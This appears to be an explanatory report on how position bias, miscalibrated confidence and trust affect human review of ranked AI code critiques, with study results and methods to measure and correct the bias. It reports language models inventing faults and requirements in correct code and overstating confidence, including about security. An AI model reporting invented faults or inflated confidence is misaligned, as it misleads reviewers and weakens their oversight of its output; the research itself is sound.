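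*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* argues that correcting only for which items people examine doesn't remove trust bias, and proposes a correction for both. But that correction relies on estimates of how much people trust each rank, and *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the results remain biased if those estimates are wrong.

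### When the order is right but the confidence is wrong

Poor calibration does a different kind of harm from poor ranking. If a critic is overconfident about every critique but still ranks them correctly, its overconfidence changes how much reviewers trust each critique and how far down the list they read, but not which critiques are listed or in what order.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a critique is worth checking if it has at least a 20% chance of being valid. The two critics in this made-up table list the same critiques in the same order:

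| Rank | Actual chance of being valid | Stated by an overconfident critic | Stated by an underconfident critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 85% | 15% |
| 4 | 15% | 75% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 60% | 1% |

The reviewer should check three critiques. If the critic is overconfident, they check all five. The last two take eight minutes, at four minutes each, and there is only a 19% chance that at least one of them is valid. If the critic is underconfident, the reviewer stops after two and skips the third, which has a 30% chance of being valid.

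An overconfident critic can also make people stop reading too early. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash may stop at a first critique marked 95% confident, even if critiques with that mark are wrong 30% of the time.

Sorting critiques by confidence can put them in the wrong order if the critic is more overconfident about some kinds of fault than others. Suppose that half of the logic critiques it marks 90% are valid, and 65% of the security critiques it marks 80%. The logic critiques then come first, even though the security critiques are more likely to be valid. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it found that models were more miscalibrated about whether code worked than about whether it was secure.

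People often don't notice that an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photo came from. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

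Participants followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI. The calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. Only 11 of the 42 people who used the overconfident AI realised it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how the AI's confidence differed from its accuracy and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised its overconfidence, and they followed its wrong advice less often. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so the results were no better overall.

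Li and Steyvers (2026) directly compared poor calibration with a wrong order in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that guess. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. Each participant did this 50 times and got feedback after each answer.

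| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for the AI's overconfidence, but they had much more trouble when its confidence was reversed. In the reversed group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. According to Li and Steyvers's model of their behaviour, those people came to ignore the AI's confidence, roughly as a reviewer ignores the AI's ranking by reading the critiques in any order.

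A reviewer would probably find both lessons harder to learn. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence in this experiment to be right 97% of the time, and participants found out the truth within seconds. A reviewer can keep a tally of the critiques they check and discover that the ones marked 95% are often wrong. But if the critic ranks a real bug too low, the reviewer may stop before reaching it, and the mistake won't appear in their tally.

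Stated confidence may also matter less than these experiments suggest. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its effect depended a lot on the quality of the explanation.

### Can critics judge which faults are real and serious?

Language models often report faults in correct code, and the faults they invent sound serious. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 small programming tasks. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met its written requirement. In some versions the models only had to answer yes or no, while in others they also had to explain the answer, or explain it and fix the code.

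These are the shares of correct solutions that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks:

| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

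Every model rejected more correct code when it had to explain and fix the problem than when it just answered yes or no. Review tools usually ask for explanations and often for fixes. But every model also accepted fewer buggy solutions when it had to explain and fix the problem. Claude's acceptance rate for buggy solutions, for example, fell from 2.4% to 0.6%.

But half of the solutions in this test were buggy, and most code that people submit for review probably has fewer bugs. If one function in ten had a bug and Claude made errors at the same rates, about three quarters of the functions it rejected would be correct.

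Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by the main fault the model claimed. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the task. It rarely complained about style or speed.

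A filter for nitpicks won't remove an invented logic error, and a critic that sorts by severity will probably rank that error above a real but minor fault. The claim about ranking is an inference, because Jin and Chen didn't ask for severity scores. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that lists the most severe issues first, with severity set by either the user or the language model.

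The rejection rates are probably out of date. Stronger models have replaced even the newest one in the test, and critics used in practice can often run the code. Jin and Chen propose running the original code and the model's fix on the same tests to see whether the fix was needed.

Severity scores still carry some information. When Lu and colleagues cut their lists from ten comments to three, they lost nearly half of the key bugs, but keeping three of the ten at random would have lost about 70%. The model's advantage may be slightly smaller than this suggests, because some lists may have had fewer than ten comments, and a random cut would lose less from a shorter list. The loss also ranged from 32% to 58% depending on how much surrounding code the model saw, and each figure is based on a few bugs.

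Sun and colleagues report results for the first comment alone. Their longest lists, written by the model DeepSeek-V3, averaged 7.2 comments. They gave each comment to a second model and checked whether that model then made exactly the change the developer had made. At least one comment on the list produced that change in 403 of 1,438 cases, and the first comment did so in 273. Reading only the first comment would therefore give about two thirds of the benefit. This measure is strict, since a valid comment about a different fault counts as a failure. Even the human reviewers' own comments succeeded in only 519 cases.

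Asking a language model to re-rank the comments made the order slightly worse, and the first comment then succeeded in 259 cases. The model had scored the comments for qualities such as readability and relevance. Sun and colleagues think the comments were already well written and the model needed to judge which issue mattered most. They got better results with a simpler method, dropping every comment that led the second model to change nothing or repeat an earlier change. The first remaining comment then succeeded in 291 cases.

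*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models generally catch severe defects more often than trivial ones, apparently because severe defects leave clearer signs in the code and the discussion around it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found the same for two of the four models it tested. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini reviewed code and then revised their own reviews, they caught 46% and 49% of high-severity defects, compared with 27% and 26% of medium ones. The other two models, both smaller, showed no clear difference. Catching severe defects more often helps get them onto the list, but neither result shows that the critic then puts them at the top.

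Pereira and colleagues also found that the usefulness of a critic's comments is a poor guide to how many bugs it catches. They tested nine systems on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, though newer models may well do better. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8.1%, yet the language models that graded the reviews rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool by how useful its reviewers found the comments could easily overlook the low detection rate, because every comment on the list can be useful even when the list omits the real bug.

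Confidence scores can also be unreliable on security. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that models' confidence was much worse at separating their correct code changes from their incorrect ones for security vulnerabilities than for ordinary bugs. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* found that every model it tested overstated how likely code was to be secure, often by a lot even when the stated confidence was 80% or more. A critic with that tendency would give real vulnerabilities low scores and put them at the bottom of the list or leave them off it, which is the opposite of the mistake Jin and Chen found.

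### Does the order of the input affect models that rank?

To rank its own critiques, an AI critic has to read them in some order, and that order can change the ranking. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three language models lists of 25 films or books to rank for a particular user. They shuffled each list 20 times. Since the items stayed the same, a reliable ranker would have produced the same ranking every time.

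The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and the data. This means that between two shuffles of the same list, the model reversed the order of 15–21% of the pairs of items on average.

Two of the methods tested made the rankings more consistent. Averaging the results of three shuffles raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. Asking the model for its top choice, removing that item, reshuffling the rest and asking again raised tau to between 0.76 and 0.83, but this took 25 passes through the model instead of one.

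A third method was the best at getting a relevant item into the top five, and in the setting where the researchers checked, it gave items from every input position a fairly equal chance of being placed there. But its rankings of the same list barely agreed with each other (tau below 0.13). So a critic could be fair to every position on average and still give each bug a rank that depends largely on luck.

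These were small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. But *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) also describes such rankers as overly dependent on input order, and suggests that the causes are the models' design and the uneven placement of relevant items in their training data. *ResRank* (2026) reports that one search-result ranker did best when a keyword search had already put the likely results first, and that reversing that order cut its average score by more than six points.

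The direction of the effect varies. *ResRank*'s model did better with good items near the start, while one of Bito and colleagues' models favoured items near the end. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) repeated Asch's experiment on three chatbots, using 200 pairs of job candidates whose descriptions had the same words in a different order. When GPT-4o had to pick one, it chose the candidate with the good traits first 65.5% of the time and the other 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash was evenly split, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose because the candidates were identical. When the chatbots rated each candidate separately, all three more often gave the higher score to the one whose bad traits came first.

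None of these tests used code critiques. But if critics behave the same way, a bug could end up low on the list just because the critic found it in the last file it read. Reviewers would then be less likely to examine it, and the critic's position bias would add to theirs. A critic that scores each critique without seeing the others would avoid this problem, but it couldn't compare them.

### Would better critics solve the problem?

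AI critics are improving fast, which should make ranking errors rarer, but people also change how they read when a ranking gets better. In Ma's model of search, a rational person stops searching sooner when the ranker is more reliable. Each remaining mistake then does more harm, because fewer people read far enough to find the misplaced item.

Suppose every list has one real bug, and an older critic puts it first 60% of the time. Reviewers know this critic is unreliable, so they read past the first critique and find the bug half the time when it is lower down. They miss it in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of lists. A newer critic puts the bug first more often, but reviewers now rarely read past the first critique and find a lower bug only 10% of the time.

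| Critic | Bug not in first place | Missed when not in first place | Missed overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Newer, much better | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Newer, somewhat better | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |

Reviewers miss fewer than half as many bugs with the much better critic as they did with the old one, even though each ranking error is nearly twice as likely to make them miss a bug. With the somewhat better critic, they miss more bugs than before. The share of lists with a misplaced bug has to fall from 40% to about 22% just to offset the change in how people read.

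Reviewers who stop early also save time, which may justify missing a minor bug but not a serious one that harms somebody else. A reviewer who saves five minutes on every change may never connect stopping early with a crash that happens months later.

No published study seems to have tested whether reviewers stop sooner as their critic gets better. They may not, especially if their employer requires an answer to every critique. A better critic should also report fewer nonexistent bugs, which would make lists shorter and easier to finish. And if critics continue to recognise severe defects more easily than trivial ones, the bugs they rank wrongly may mostly be small. The danger is greatest when a critic is good enough that people stop checking the rest of its list, but it still occasionally ranks a serious bug fourth.

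## How can position bias in a review be measured and reduced?

A company can measure position bias by showing reviewers the same critiques in different orders and comparing which ones they accept. Reducing the bias is harder because each remedy addresses only one cause, and most take extra time or discard a useful ranking.

### A direct test

Researchers would need critiques whose validity they already know. They could plant a bug in each of several code changes and write five critiques per change, some describing real faults and others invented ones. A program would put the critiques in a random order for each reviewer. It would record which critiques the reviewer opens, how long they spend in the code each one refers to, which critiques they accept, and whether they approve the change.

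The researchers would then compare how often people accept the same critique at different ranks. They need the false critiques too, because reviewers might accept more of everything at the top, which would be position bias but wouldn't make them any better at judging the top critiques.

This formula gives the approximate number of reviewers needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

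Here p and q are the acceptance rates at the two ranks. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Rates to tell apart | Reviewers per group |
| --- | --- |
| 61% and 36% | About 60 |
| 50% and 40% | About 385 |
| 52% and 43% | About 480 |
| 50% and 45% | About 1,560 |

The rates in the first and third rows are the ones Fregnan and colleagues found for their two planted bugs, in groups of 50 and 56 people. Their experiment was about the right size to detect the larger gap, but it needed roughly nine times as many people to detect the smaller one.

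Researchers can recruit fewer people if each person reviews several changes. For example, 77 reviewers who each check ten changes provide the 770 reviews needed to tell 50% from 40%, as long as position affects them all to a similar degree. But after several changes, reviewers may start to suspect that somebody is planting bugs.

To separate the effects of trust and effort, the researchers could tell half the reviewers that the order is random and the other half that the critic put its best critiques first. If position matters more in the second group, beliefs about the ranking explain the difference. The second group would have been told something false, so the researchers should correct it afterwards.

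People may also behave differently in a study because nothing bad happens if they miss a bug. Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding simulated threats to the X-ray images. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice. Stewart and Kukucka suggest a similar test for face searches, such as adding the faces of people who died before the crime.

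A company could add false critiques to ordinary code reviews, provided it stops anyone from acting on them. Each would take a few minutes. Planting real bugs is riskier, because one could end up in the product.

### Swapping neighbours in everyday use

A company with thousands of reviews can learn a lot from much smaller changes to the order. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes how Thumbtack, a website for hiring plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, did this with its search results. Thumbtack left half of its traffic unchanged. In the other half, it picked one of 11 pairs of positions at random and swapped the professionals in them. Ten of the pairs were neighbours, from 1 and 2 down to 10 and 11, and the last pair was 11 and 19.

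Thumbtack decided against shuffling whole lists because customers would have seen much worse results. Customers might also have noticed that the order made no sense, stopped trusting it and read the list differently. The experiment would then have measured how people read a random list rather than a well-ranked one. The direct test described above has the same weakness if reviewers notice that the order is random.

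The calculation needs only four rates. Suppose critiques A and B normally come first and second on an AI critic's list, and the company sometimes swaps them:

| | Accepted at rank 1 | Accepted at rank 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critique A | 60% | 42% |
| Critique B | 40% | 28% |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The same two critiques get 70% as many acceptances at rank 2 as at rank 1. Without the swaps, the company would see only A's 60% at rank 1 and B's 28% at rank 2. It would conclude that rank 2 gets 47% as many acceptances as rank 1, because it would mistake A's higher quality for an effect of position. The company can repeat this for each pair of adjacent ranks and multiply the results. If rank 3 gets 80% as many acceptances as rank 2, it gets 56% as many as rank 1 (0.7 × 0.8).

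Thumbtack found a large position bias in the first few places and much less further down. The bias was still much smaller than the company had estimated from its ordinary records. The swaps also had little effect on how many visitors contacted a professional. That share was 0.47% lower in the half with swaps, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The company then used its estimates to correct each professional's past contact rate, which is an input to its ranking system. In a randomised test, the new system raised the share of visitors who contacted someone by 1.6%. The system also included other new features, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

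Thumbtack could tell how far customers scrolled, but Demsyn-Jones argues that this wasn't enough to measure the bias. Even when customers had scrolled past at least ten professionals, the number of contacts fell faster down the page than the company's estimate of quality did. Customers may scroll past a name without considering it, or consider it and still prefer one nearer the top. A review tool that records only which critiques appeared on the screen would have the same problem.

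### Correcting the records

Once a company knows how often reviewers examine each rank, it can correct its acceptance records by inverse weighting, which means dividing each acceptance by the chance that a reviewer examined the critique at that rank. Suppose a critique appears 100 times at a rank that reviewers examine half the time, and they accept it 30 times. Each acceptance counts as two, which gives 60, the number we would expect if every reviewer had examined the critique.

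*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* lists three assumptions behind this method:

- Acceptance depends only on whether people examine an item and on its merit.
- The company knows the examination chances.
- None of those chances is zero. If nobody ever opens the seventh critique, there are no acceptances to weight.

Errors in the examination chances can badly distort the corrected results. If the company believes that reviewers examine the critique a quarter of the time when they examine it half the time, the 30 acceptances count as 120 out of 100. Demsyn-Jones (2024), in *Position bias in features*, shows that this kind of error is likely when people use raw click rates as the examination chances, because raw rates exaggerate position bias. Weighting by them gives items low in the list too much credit. In several simulated scenarios, weighted click rates led to worse rankings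 than uncorrected click rates.

Even correct weights can give unreliable results. If reviewers examine a rank only 5% of the time, one careless acceptance there counts as 20 acceptances.

Trust bias is a deeper problem. Suppose all reviewers examine rank 1 and half of them examine rank 3. Those who examine a valid critique accept it 80% of the time at either rank. But because they trust the top of the list, they accept 40% of the invalid critiques they examine at rank 1 and only 20% at rank 3. The table shows what happens when each critique appears 100 times:

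| Critique | Acceptances | After inverse weighting | After also correcting for trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, rank 1 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Valid, rank 3 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Invalid, rank 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Invalid, rank 3 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

In the earlier example, inverse weighting leaves the invalid critique at the top with twice the score of the invalid one at rank 3. Counting each acceptance at rank 3 four times instead of twice would make their scores equal, but the valid critique at that rank would then score 160, so no single weight works for both valid and invalid critiques. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* proves that this holds in general when trust varies by rank, unless we already know which items are good.

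The solution is to subtract before dividing:

corrected score = (acceptances − acceptances expected if invalid) / (acceptances expected if valid − acceptances expected if invalid)

This is (40 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 1, or 100%, for the valid critique at rank 3 and (10 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0 for the invalid one. To use the formula, a company needs to know how often reviewers accept valid and invalid critiques at each rank. It could measure this directly with planted critiques, provided they are about as convincing as real ones.

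### Using a language model instead of an experiment

Some companies have too little traffic for live experiments, or managers who won't allow them. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, tried to estimate position bias without one at Viator, a website that sells tours and activities. They had GPT-4o-mini score the relevance of each result in 8,439 past searches from 0 to 100, then compared clicks on results with the same score in different places. If results scoring 80 get clicks 10% of the time in first place and 4% in fifth, the method estimates that people examine fifth place 40% as often as first.

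This works only if position is unrelated to relevance among results with the same score. To check, Petrov and colleagues repeated the estimate for results with excellent, good and fair scores, and the three curves almost coincided. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Viator's own ranking system may use information that the model doesn't, such as which tours people tend to book. The top results in all three groups would then be more relevant than their scores suggest, and the curves could agree even if they all exaggerated position bias.

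Petrov and colleagues used the estimates to train a new ranking system. On past data, it matched the existing one on the standard measure and did about 2% better on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from low positions. They were still planning live tests.

The same method could suit AI critiques, since a critique that scores 80 might come first on one list and fourth on another. But a critic that has run the code may have evidence that a bug is real, which a model reading only the critique lacks. The method would then count some of the effect of that evidence as position bias. Swapping the order of the critiques in a few hundred lists would be a useful check.

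### Hiding the ranking or warning people about it

Nobody seems to have tested a remedy for position bias on a list of AI critiques, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

If reviewers rely too much on the ranking, the obvious remedy is to hide it by shuffling the list and removing the scores. The Dutch police have considered this for their fingerprint lists, but *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* calls for further research into how it would affect examiners' work. The paper's example of overreliance is that examiners may pay less attention to the other prints, or skip them, if 95% of matches are at the top of the list.

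That example also shows that shuffling would slow the examiner down. An examiner with a good ranking usually finds the match at once, but in a shuffled list of 15 prints, the match is in eighth place on average. The delay may be worthwhile for fingerprints, because a court needs the examiner's opinion to be independent of the computer's, but a code reviewer mainly needs to find the bugs.

Shuffling also doesn't make anyone read further. A reviewer who checks two critiques out of five will still skip three, but which three will be random.

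A warning would be cheaper and would keep the ranking. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested warnings on 3,600 people, mostly Americans, who used a mock search engine to read about the two main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. Some people saw the 15 pages that favoured one candidate above the 15 that favoured the other. The table shows how many more of them supported the candidate at the top after searching than before:

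| What people saw | Increase in support |
| --- | --- |
| No warning | 39.0% |
| A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured | 22.1% |
| The banner and a label on every result | 13.8% |

The labels also led people to spend more time on lower results, especially around the sixteenth, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating between the candidates eliminated the effect. That is partly true by definition, since an alternating list favours neither candidate, and people may still have given the top results more weight.

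These warnings told people which way the ranking leaned. A review tool usually can't do that for a particular list, because if it could detect that a critique was ranked too high, it could move the critique. It could only give a general warning that the order may be wrong. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of health searches by Ludolph and colleagues, in which general warnings about misleading information did little unless they came with facts. A warning based on a direct test, such as "this critic often ranks security bugs too low", might do better.

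### Requiring a verdict on every critique

If the problem is that reviewers skip critiques, the tool can require them to accept or reject every critique before closing a review. Survey researchers have tested something similar by comparing lists where people tick everything that applies with lists where they must answer yes or no to each item.

*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons of these formats with university students. Students chose 5.0 items on average when they had to answer for every item and 4.1 when they only had to tick the ones that applied, but answering for every item took about two and a half times as long.

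Skipping seems to explain much of the difference. Among students who answered the tick-all questions quickly, items were ticked significantly more often in the first three places than in the last three on eight of the ten questions that appeared in both orders. Among slower students, this happened on only one. The slower students also ticked about as many items as students who had to answer every item.

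Requiring an answer for every item doesn't always reduce position bias. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports four comparisons with American adults. When people ticked the personal traits that described them, they chose the first trait on the list 14.4 percentage points more often than the last. When they had to answer for each trait, the difference disappeared (−1.4 points). In the other three comparisons, the format made almost no difference to the order effect.

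Requiring answers also produced more "yes" answers. For questions about bad experiences, such as losing a home, the average increase was 8 points. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate, since people rarely invent such experiences. With critiques, some of the extra acceptances would be mistakes, since programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

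Breast screening shows that experts can keep up their standards when every case needs a verdict. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women. The experts' rate of detecting cancer held steady over as many as 200 cases without a break. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. In the trial that supplied these data, some pairs of experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so that the cases one read last, when tired, were the ones the other read first. Reversing the order made no difference in short sessions, which makes sense if the experts weren't getting worse.

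We can't attribute this to the required verdicts, because there was no comparison group that could skip cases. An expert also typically reads a mammogram in 36 seconds, while checking a critique may take several minutes. A reviewer with five critiques and ten minutes can meet the requirement by clicking "reject" on the last three without looking at the code. The tool could require a short reason with each verdict, but it should do so for acceptances as well as rejections, because people in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer of the AI's figures when only rejecting took extra work.

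### Judging the code first

Recording a judgement of the code before opening the list can stop the first critique from influencing a reviewer's opinion, which shuffling and required verdicts will not do. Dutch fingerprint examiners similarly analyse the mark from the crime scene before they see the suggested print, so that they don't find features in a blurred mark just because the clear print has them.

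Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding face-recognition scores until the user has recorded a decision. The user could change the decision after seeing the scores, but the system would keep both versions. This would show how often people change their minds to agree with the computer, though it might not prevent bias.

In the earlier experiment, physicians seemed to defer less to the AI when they made their own diagnosis first, though their final accuracy was about the same. Reviewing code without help can also take most of an hour. A reviewer could instead spend five minutes on the code and write down the riskiest part before opening the list. This might also help with bugs the critic missed, but it wouldn't change which critiques the reviewer checks first.

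### Shuffle everything or only a little?

A company that shuffles every list loses any benefit from its ranking. In the earlier example with five critiques, a perfect ranking added about 0.4 valid acceptances per list, so shuffling one list in 20 would lose about 0.02 per list on average. Swapping one random pair of neighbouring critiques in half of the lists would lose about the same, because most swaps in that example exchange two valid critiques or two invalid ones.

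Shuffling every list makes more sense when the ranking is hardly better than chance or reviewers actually check every critique, because losing the ranked order then does little harm.

Occasional changes to the order are better for measuring the bias, but they don't reduce it for reviewers who see the normal order. The benefit comes later, if the company uses the results to correct its records and train a better ranking. Meanwhile, a swap will sometimes push a real bug below the point where a reviewer stops. The company could exempt critiques marked as severe, but then it wouldn't learn how position affects them.
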